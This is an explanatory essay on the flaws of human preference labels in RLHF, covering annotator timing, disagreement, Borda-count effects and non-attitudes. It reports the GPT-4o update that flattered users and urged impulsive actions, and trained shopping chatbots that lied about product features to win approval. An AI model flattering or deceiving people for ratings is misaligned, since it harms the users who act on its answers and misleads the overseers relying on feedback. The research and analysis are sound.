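| Ten-day deadline | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** |
| **Mean of peak and end** | **2** | **2** |

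If both annotators feel a steady 1 towards answer B, they choose A under either rule and give the same label. Only the excitable annotator's curve contains a hint that something is wrong with the deadline.

The choice of rule matters when the parts of an answer are reordered. If A gave the deadline first and the sympathy last, and the excitable annotator reacted to each part as before, her average would still be 2, but the mean of peak and end would rise to 4. Compared with an answer she liked at a steady 3, A would lose by the average and win by the mean of peak and end. If annotators judge by peaks and endings, a policy could earn more reward by putting its warmest sentence last, even though this wouldn't help the tenant with the deposit.

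### Peaks and endings

The best-known evidence that people judge this way comes from experiments on discomfort. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C. This still hurt, but less for most of them. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 students chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Of the 21 students who had felt clear relief at the end, 17 chose the longer trial. The 11 who had not were split almost evenly.

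The students had reported their discomfort on a dial throughout, which might have drawn their attention to the worst and last moments. Kahneman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without the dial, and 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial. Most of the students in the original experiment knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge when they chose.

Related studies found the same pattern with short films and with colonoscopies that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. People rated their feelings during the experience and gave an overall verdict afterwards. Their most intense rating and their final rating together predicted the verdict well, and duration made no detectable difference.

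These results are better evidence that people neglect duration than that they ignore the middle of an experience. In one study, people judged a series of discomfort ratings of 2, 5, 8 and 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5 and 8. Adding the 4 lowers the mean of the peak and end from 8 to 6, which is consistent with that judgment, but it also lowers the ordinary average from 5 to 4.75. The milder ending of the longer cold-water trial lowers its average discomfort too, so a student who averaged his pain instead of adding it up could also have chosen that trial.

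A later meta-analysis supports this. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a large correlation (0.58) between peak-and-end ratings and overall verdicts, equivalent to about a third of the variation in the verdicts. Duration had almost no effect, and the beginning of an experience mattered less than its peak and end. However, the average of the whole experience predicted verdicts about as well as the peak and end did. Tully and Meyvis had already argued in *Questioning the End Effect* (2016) that people do not inherently give endings extra weight.

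The experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe involved pain, noise and films, and none tested how people judge a language model's answers. There is reason to expect different results there, because an annotator can reread the middle of an answer before choosing and has to judge the answer rather than how it felt to read it. Annotators' known liking for long answers also fits poorly with duration neglect, and the prefix bias that Lambert mentions gives extra weight to the beginning. A direct test would move one warm sentence from the start of an answer to the end, change nothing else, and see whether annotators' choices changed.

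Even if annotators did judge by peaks and endings, the average of their reactions over the whole reading would not necessarily be a better target. Kahneman and colleagues could call the students' choice a mistake because pain was what mattered in that case. But a tenant reads legal advice to get a deposit back, so an annotator would be doing her job well if she disregarded most of what she felt while reading and asked only whether the advice would work.

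### Approval over a conversation

A label on one answer also doesn't capture how the answer affects the rest of the conversation. Suppose the tenant grows angrier with each message, and each time the model agrees that the landlord is a crook and that she is right to be furious. She might approve of every reply and then post his name and address online, even though no single reply told her to.

Some methods train on more than one turn. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes multi-turn reinforcement learning as extending the horizon across the turns of a conversation or a simulated continuation of it. The tenant's fourth reply could then affect the reward for the model's first answer. Her approval could still mislead the training, though, if she was pleased with the whole conversation when it ended.

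OpenAI ran into trouble with short-term approval in April 2025. On Friday 25 April, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

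OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the update and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future, but did not explain in the post how it would measure that satisfaction.

OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which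 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The checks before launch relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use it. Those users seemed to like the update. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

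OpenAI's explanation does not establish that thumbs-up data alone caused the episode. The company called it an early assessment, blamed several changes together, and published no experiment that removed them one at a time. A thumbs rating also differs from a preference label because a user volunteers it about a single answer. The launch tests, which missed the problem, are more relevant to RLHF because they included side-by-side choices. Users' immediate approval did not alert the company to a fault that became obvious within a weekend of general use.

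### Ratings collected two days later

Measuring how people's opinions of an answer change requires asking them more than once. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension, BITE, to do this. When a person finishes a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, BITE prompts them for ratings on five-point scales. It then monitors their Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording. When it finds one, it shows them the old conversation and prompts them for new ratings.

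Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and 71 received both sets of ratings. The second set came 44 hours after the first on average:

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
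| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five changes were for the worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not remain so after the usual correction for testing five qualities. Ratings that start near the top of a five-point scale also have more room to fall than to rise, so some decline could appear without any change of mind. A control group that rated the same conversations twice without using the answers would have helped rule this out.

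An email is also weak evidence that anyone acted on an answer, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge. The BITE extension measures similar wording by dividing the number of distinct words that the email and the conversation share by the number that appear in either, and it requires a result above 0.5. A landlord's reply with 30 distinct words would score at most 0.375 against a conversation with 80, even if the conversation contained all 30. BITE would therefore miss many of the short messages that tell people how their plans turned out.

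The interviews help explain why opinions change. One participant, completely sure of ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, emailed it to colleagues. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. The participant confirmed this with another source and lowered the rating. As with the tenant's false deadline, nothing in the text revealed the error. Checking can also raise a rating, as it did for another participant who consulted research papers.

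### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Developers can't easily have thousands of annotators act on an answer and see what happens before they judge it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome first.

They start from two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $s$ be the state of the world, $z$ the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit she can expect when she acts on it. In simplified form, the values are

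$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $b$ is what the user believes about the world, and $P_W$ is what a separate world model predicts. The foresight value depends on beliefs that the conversation may have created. The world model does not take the conversation as input, so the policy's claims cannot bias its predictions.

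Suppose answer A leaves the tenant 80% sure that the deadline is ten days, and she plans to go to court on day eleven. The plan is worth 1 if the deadline is ten days and −1 if it is thirty. Its foresight value is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If the world model assigns the ten-day deadline a 5% chance, the hindsight value is $0.05 - 0.95 = -0.9$. A more confident tone could make her 95% sure and raise the foresight value to 0.9, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.9 because her plan would be the same.

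Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that help people shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot had access to every product's features. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

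A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied 10,000 training preferences for each task. When it judged the chatbot right after the conversation, training steadily raised the customer's satisfaction, while the true value of the customer's purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before judging, satisfaction and true value rose together.

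The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways, with 100 people for each. The participants gave one rating after deciding whether to buy and another after the buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
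| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical. An annotator who judged the two chatbots at the end of a conversation would have had little reason to prefer the honest one, however precisely she reported her satisfaction.

The gap is probably larger in this experiment than it would be for most questions. The customers could not inspect the products, so a false claim carried no penalty until the purchase. Delaying the judgment helps less when readers can see the fault in an answer as they read it. The term "RLHF" also applies only loosely here, because a language model supplied the training preferences for both chatbots and people only evaluated the results.

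Simulated hindsight depends on the accuracy of the world model. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do limited harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to exploit them. But if the world model also included the false ten-day deadline, it would simulate a landlord who had broken the law, and the evaluator would approve of answer A. In the shopping task, a table listed the true features of every product. A developer with an equally reliable source on tenancy law could check the deadline without simulating anything.

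In RLHS, the evaluator still makes an ordinary choice between two answers. The gains came from changing what she knew when she chose, not from recording her reaction in more detail.

### Which judgment should count

A later judgment is not always better. The landlord might happen to pay on the eighth day, and the tenant would then remember the false deadline as good advice. She might also blame a sound answer because the landlord had gone bankrupt. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their participants' second ratings were more accurate or reflected changed expectations or hindsight bias.

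People also change their minds when they learn nothing new. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcohol use. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

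When participants saw the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often on harder pairs. If each answer were an independent draw at those rates, two answers from the same person to the same pair would conflict in up to 11–32% of cases. The 6–20% range combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so it doesn't show how much of the change came with time. To study change over time, the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

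For some people, the drift was large enough to affect training. Keswani and colleagues compared 147 participants who were consistent in both their repeated choices and their fitted models with 153 who were inconsistent in both. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the inconsistent group. When the researchers trained on one session and tested on later ones, that group's error rate grew over time in three of four cases.

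The same record of choices can support opposite decisions about what to train on. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, a developer should trust their earlier choices, but if practice was helping them work out what they cared about, the later choices are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that developers would also need people's reasons.

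Kidney allocation is a moral question without an agreed answer, and the participants saw no consequences between sessions. We can therefore learn little about factual advice from their changes of mind. If the tenant lowers her rating because she has read the statute, the developer knows why she changed it and which rating to keep.

### Rating while reading

There is a good case for asking annotators for a single judgment after they have read the whole answer. Answer B correctly gives a thirty-day deadline, which is bad news for the tenant. An annotator who reported her feelings from moment to moment might report a dip at "thirty", and a reward based on those reports would penalise the truth. By the end, she can set her disappointment aside. She can also revise her reaction to a surprising claim once the next sentence justifies it. Her final verdict can take account of everything she felt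 while reading, and she can decide which feelings to ignore.

Live ratings are also hard to match to the words that caused them. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs met this problem long ago. In TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches a program act and presses a key to approve or disapprove. By the time she presses it, the program has moved on. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each press among several recent actions, according to how likely a person is to take that long to react to each one. When people rate the emotion in a recording as it plays, researchers have to allow for longer delays, often a few seconds.

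Those delays matter in text because an annotator reading 240 words a minute covers four words a second. If she takes two seconds to move a slider, she has read eight more words. The false sentence in answer A has only seven, so her disapproval would be recorded against whatever follows it. Developers could shift every rating back by two seconds, but if her delay varied between one and three, the correction would still be off by up to four words in either direction. Readers also skip and reread, which timing alone doesn't show. Spreading the credit over recent words, as TAMER does with actions, would bring back the credit assignment problem on the scale of a sentence.

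It is also unclear what a live rating measures. COACH (MacGlashan et al., 2017) is based on the finding that people's feedback on an action depends on how well the learner is already doing. A trainer may praise a robot's first clumsy success and ignore the same movement once it has become routine. COACH therefore treats feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. If live ratings work the same way, a rise in the annotator's curve might mean only that a paragraph was better than she expected from the previous one.

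Moving a slider also takes attention that an annotator needs for the text. Kahneman's students could work a dial because they had a single sensation to report and little else to do. Passive recordings, such as those of brain activity, would spare the annotator this effort, but developers would still have to work out which words she was reacting to.

A final verdict has the opposite weakness, since it can hide a doubt that deserved attention. The annotator in the tenant example hesitated over the ten days but still chose A. Developers could catch such doubts by collecting live ratings while training only on the final choices. They would send any passage where several annotators' ratings dipped to a lawyer. If the ratings lagged the text by a few words, it would do little harm, because the lawyer would read the surrounding sentences too.

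## Disagreement between annotators and within one annotator

A second annotator comparing the tenant's two answers may choose B. The first annotator may choose B too if she sees the pair again next week. Standard training pools all these labels and fits a single set of scores to them, regardless of why they differ.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance. It compares the observed rate, $p_o$, with the rate $p_e$ that two people would reach if each kept her usual mix of labels but assigned them at random:

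$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If annotators choose the first and second answers equally often, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.5. The agreement rates of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues report for early RLHF projects then correspond to kappas of 0.26 to 0.54.

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most answers. If two people each label 95% of answers acceptable, they will agree on 90.5% by chance, so actual agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. *SpecEval* (2025) gives this explanation for the low kappas among people who checked whether models' answers followed written rules, since most of the answers did.

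Annotator agreement in recent datasets ranges from near chance to almost perfect. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three people judged the same conversations. Pairs of them preferred the same answer 57.6% of the time on average, with kappas between −0.02 and 0.23. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), people compared written descriptions of sounds and reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.41 to 0.45. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference.

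That last figure is not directly comparable with the others because it is a weighted kappa, which counts "better" and "slightly better" as a near match, and because the researchers had already removed outlying judgments. Reviewing annotations can raise agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the annotation vendor had at least two people review each annotation.

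People also disagree with themselves. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters answered five questions twice and gave exactly the same rating 82% of the time. This inconsistency limits how often two people can agree. If all annotators had the same preference on every pair but each picked the wrong answer 13% of the time, two of them would agree 77% of the time. With an error rate just under 25%, they would agree 63% of the time.

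The early RLHF rates are therefore equally consistent with no real difference of opinion and with 13% of people always preferring the other answer. Developers have to ask the same person more than once to tell these cases apart.

### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators can give the tenant's pair opposite labels for very different reasons:

| Cause | What happened | If they judge the pair again | What developers can do |
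|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One of them skimmed B | Her choice may change | Discard or down-weight her label |
| An ambiguous task | Nobody told them whether the tenant wanted comfort or a plan, so they guessed | Either choice may change | Add the missing context |
| Different readings of "helpful" | One took it to mean accurate and the other supportive | Both repeat their choices | Define the word, or ask about accuracy and tone separately |
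| Different values | Both found A kinder and B more accurate, but they gave kindness different weight | Both repeat their choices | Decide how to weigh their preferences, or train separate models |

Asking an annotator the same question again helps to detect carelessness, but it cannot show whether annotators disagree because they hold different values or because they read the instruction differently. To find out, developers would have to ask them what they took the instruction to mean.

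In *The Limits of Preferences*, a talk at a 2025 machine learning workshop, Pyatkin argued that annotators often disagree because they hold different viewpoints, not because they make errors. She also attributed some disagreement to underspecified tasks.

Developers sometimes create disagreement by giving annotators different instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. For example, annotators for one part of an Anthropic dataset had to prefer helpful and honest answers, while those for the other part had to prefer answers that did not comply with harmful requests. Two careful annotators could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways. When a reward model is trained on the combined data, its input does not include the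 instruction behind each label.

### A weak majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility and 40% prefer B to A by 5 units. On average, B is better by $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$ units. Whether the labels favour B depends on how often people make errors:

| How people choose | Share of labels for A | Gap in the fitted scores | True average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
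| Without error | 60% | A ahead by 0.41 | B ahead by 1.4 |
| Each by the Bradley–Terry formula | 44% | B ahead by 0.24 | B ahead by 1.4 |
| The same, with both preferences five times as strong | 60% | A ahead by 0.39 | B ahead by 7 |

In the second row, annotators' errors make the labels favour B, the right answer. The majority prefers A so weakly that 27% of its members choose B by mistake, while the minority almost never chooses A. If both preferences grow stronger, everyone has more at stake but errors become rarer, and at about 1.6 times the original strength the labels switch to A, so training favours the wrong answer. At five times the original strength, hardly anyone makes an error and only the sizes of the groups matter.

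Losing information about preference strength does more harm when annotators' feedback is pooled and the people with strong preferences are in the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises school students on college applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is a small improvement for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money.

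This reasoning assumes that one person's unit of utility is worth the same as another's, which preference labels cannot establish. A developer who rejects this assumption needs another reason to side with the minority, such as a rule that nobody should miss out on information about financial aid.

### Why RLHF follows the Borda count

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which answers people compare. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who choose answer $a$ over answer $b$. The Borda score of $a$ is the average of $p(a,b)$ over all other answers $b$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward modelling ranks answers by their Borda scores if the reward model has unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs and can give each answer any reward.

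The reason can be seen from the Bradley–Terry loss. At its minimum, every answer satisfies

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Predicted wins rise with $r(a)$, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. A person who would be devastated to lose $a$ adds at most one win per comparison.

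Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO follows the Borda count too. In one of their examples, three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | **1.33** | 1 | **1.33** |
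| Borda score | 49.8% | **50.3%** | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins because it is slightly better than something most people dislike. Its lead is tiny, but strong optimisation could magnify it.

The mix of comparisons can matter as much as people's opinions. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups disagree about the best of three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO ranks higher, although nobody's opinion has changed. This happens with an unlimited number of labels, so collecting more would not fix it.

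The comparison with voting has limits. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election picks a winner from a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. Each annotator also sees only a small fraction of the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model, but Dai and Fleisig consider such strategic voting a less pressing problem when there are very many alternatives and the result is a set of scores.

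### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put bounds on the damage. They assume that each person has her own utilities, between 0 and 1, and chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s\,(u_i(A) - u_i(B))\big)$$

A larger $s$ means fewer errors. (The original notation is $\beta$, but here $\beta$ already stands for the penalty on drifting from the starting model.) The distortion of a training method is the best average utility any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

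The 60–40 example fits this model if A is worth 0.2 to each member of the majority, B is worth 1 to each member of the minority, and everything else is worth 0. The second row of the earlier table then corresponds to $s = 5$ and the third to $s = 25$. A's average utility is 0.12 and B's is 0.4. At $s = 25$, RLHF with no limit on drift would converge to A, and people would get on average 30% of the utility B would give them.

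For large $s$, Gölz and colleagues obtain these worst-case bounds:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one label per person | At least about $s/2$ | At least about $s/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $s$, at most of order $s^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $s$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About $s/2$ | About $s/2$ |

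The first row holds even with unlimited labels. Take $s = 5$ and suppose 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the labels don't show which answer is special, even though its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other answer.

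Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the alternative in the last row, does not give each answer a single score. It looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other policy within the same drift limit. Those other policies include the one with the highest average utility, so the average utility of NLHF's policy cannot fall too far below the highest.

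NLHF does not help the minority in the 60–40 example. With only two answers and no limit on drift, it also picks the answer that wins more than half the labels, which at $s = 25$ is A. Its advantage comes from cases with more answers. In the case behind the exponential bound, most labels compare A and B with a third answer, C, which the starting model almost never writes, so the fitted scores mainly reflect how A and B do against C. The drift limit keeps the policy from writing C often, so the policy has to choose between A and B using scores that poorly reflect how they compare with each other.

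The exponential bound requires a large mismatch between the answers people label and the answers the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Developers often take the answers for labelling from the model they are about to train, so the bound may have little relevance to those cases.

### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can also produce a winner when people would have accepted either answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, so people may accept either year depending on which history they have in mind.

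In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged language models' answers to 107 questions about topics such as religion, language and work. Each question had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. Individual participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of the 321 judgments (three per question).

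The 79% figure does not show that the extra answers reflected distinct points of view, because participants accepted answers readily. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had at least two answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct views. On the use of Malay in private companies, for instance, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

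Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the winning answer discards other acceptable answers. Answer C came top on only 14 questions, although a majority accepted it on 73. Part of that difference may come from how they broke ties, since 41% of the questions had no single most accepted answer.

A reward model scores every answer, so it can give two good answers nearly equal scores without discarding the runner-up. The runner-up is lost later if strong optimisation magnifies the small difference in scores. Chua and colleagues did not test whether this happens, because they trained neither a reward model nor a policy. Their method would still be useful for annotation, because separate judgments of acceptability can show that both answers are good or both bad.

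### Answers from people who have no opinion

A more basic objection is that some labels do not express a preference at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave barely related answers. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to RLHF. They divide annotators' responses into four types:

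| Type | What lies behind the response | What they advise |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing, except that the task required an answer | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret the response cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as an answer the annotator did not read | Fix the task or screen annotators |
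| Genuine preference | A real view or taste, which may not be fully settled | Train on it, and represent disagreement |

They accept that many RLHF tasks differ from Converse's surveys, since people can easily have a real preference between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. They are concerned with judgments about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

#### The same answer rated twice

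Their first test uses PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated models' answers on a 100-point scale. They looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same content more than once, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 such pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. An appendix gives a rate of 55% for a much larger pool of pairs at the same similarity threshold, without clearly explaining the discrepancy. In more than half of the 136 pairs, the two answers were not identical, so some of the differences in rating may have been justified.

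Requiring the same question, answer and model left 44 cases. In the most memorable one, a person typed "Hello" and the model replied, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same annotator rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases as follows:

| Type | Cases | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 |
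| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 |

The 57% in the table is the share of non-attitudes among PRISM ratings that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so it does not show how common non-attitudes are among all PRISM ratings. Estimating that would require a sample that also included people who gave the same rating twice.

The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of what someone could plausibly have a preference about. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But an annotator might have rated "Hi there!" highly after a rude answer and poorly after a charming one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what annotators were thinking and that other researchers might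 classify borderline cases differently.

#### The same request in different words

The second test uses PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged that in three pairs, both requests asked for the same thing in different words. On those three pairs, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two requests. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

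In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful. Annotators rated the milder one at least 15 points higher in about 8% of cases. The researchers interpret these cases as non-attitudes, but only one researcher had decided which request was worse. Seven pairs are also too few to determine how much wording matters in general. In a follow-up survey of 15 participants, two (about 13%) were inconsistent by at least 15 points.

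These tests measure ratings, and some of the inconsistency may come from the rating scale. A person who rates an answer 60 one day and 80 the next might still prefer it to the same alternative on both days. To find out how many preference labels are unstable, developers would have to ask annotators to make the same choices again, as Keswani and colleagues did with choices about kidney patients.

#### Removing inconsistent annotators

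Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of her ratings chosen at random}}$$

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistent annotators were only adding random noise, the two averages should have been about the same. Removing high-inconsistency annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance.

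There are several reasons to treat these figures with caution:

- The measure can penalise careful judgment. An annotator who gives every privacy request 80 scores zero, while one who distinguishes a question about a chief executive's degree from a request for a child's records scores higher. The filter may therefore favour people who judge by topic.
- The 13.2 points separate the two halves. If the halves contributed equal numbers of ratings, removing one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.
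- The paper's discussion describes the filter as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but the appendix divides them at the median, which removes half.
- The appendix simulates panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests with only the more consistent half and for 11 with only the less consistent half. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many changes to expect from any filter.

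The results show that removing annotators for inconsistency could also change which views the dataset represents, but not that the remaining verdicts are more accurate.

#### Objections to the argument

One alternative view that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that random inconsistencies average out over many labels. This is right for people who choose at random. Suppose 30% of annotators have no opinion and toss a coin, while 80% of the rest prefer A. A still wins 71% of the labels, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90 but still favors A. Non-attitudes do the most damage when the people who have them share a bias. If only 60% of the people with an opinion prefer A, and those without one always pick B because it is longer, A wins just 42% of the labels.

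Another objection is that annotators are inconsistent simply because they aren't paying attention. The reply is that inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of content, and remain among annotators who pass attention checks. A further objection is that checks cost too much. The reply is that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project, for example, would add $250. This would identify unreliable annotators, though it could not show whether someone had no opinion or had made one up on the spot.

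They also concede that human feedback may become less important as developers use more automatic rewards, and that nobody knows how common these problems are across RLHF datasets. Most importantly, they say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting labels in this way would improve a reward model. There is a strong case for repeating some items, because it is cheap and measures something developers need to know, but a much weaker one for discarding labels based on the results.

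### Modelling the differences

Developers can also keep all the labels and change the model they fit to them. The simplest extension gives each annotator $i$ her own reliability $s_i$:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_i\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)$$

If an annotator labels by tossing a coin, her fitted $s_i$ is close to 0 and her labels have little influence on the scores. This handles carelessness well but differences in values badly, because all annotators still share the same $r$. In the 60–40 example, a minority annotator who consistently chooses B would look unreliable, or even as if she were deliberately choosing the worse answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models could fit many of the patterns they found, but argue that different types of response need different treatment.

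Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects people's judgments. When they tested this on the Anthropic dataset with the two sets of instructions, the model detected the conflict even though the data didn't label it. This helped against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because many of them set helpfulness against harmlessness. Giving more weight to the low end of the range made the reward model much less likely to prefer the harmful answer.

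A wide range still does not show whether annotators were careless, misunderstood the task or had different values. It also cannot be used to recover the average utility in the 60–40 example. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average utility from anonymous labels when there are at least two types of people.

Shirali and colleagues show how to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and partly correct DPO's objective, when each label comes with a second one from the same annotator. With labels from every type of person on every pair, developers can in principle find the right policy, but any DPO-style loss that does so can use only the pairs on which all the types agree. To use the other pairs, developers have to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computing and storage.

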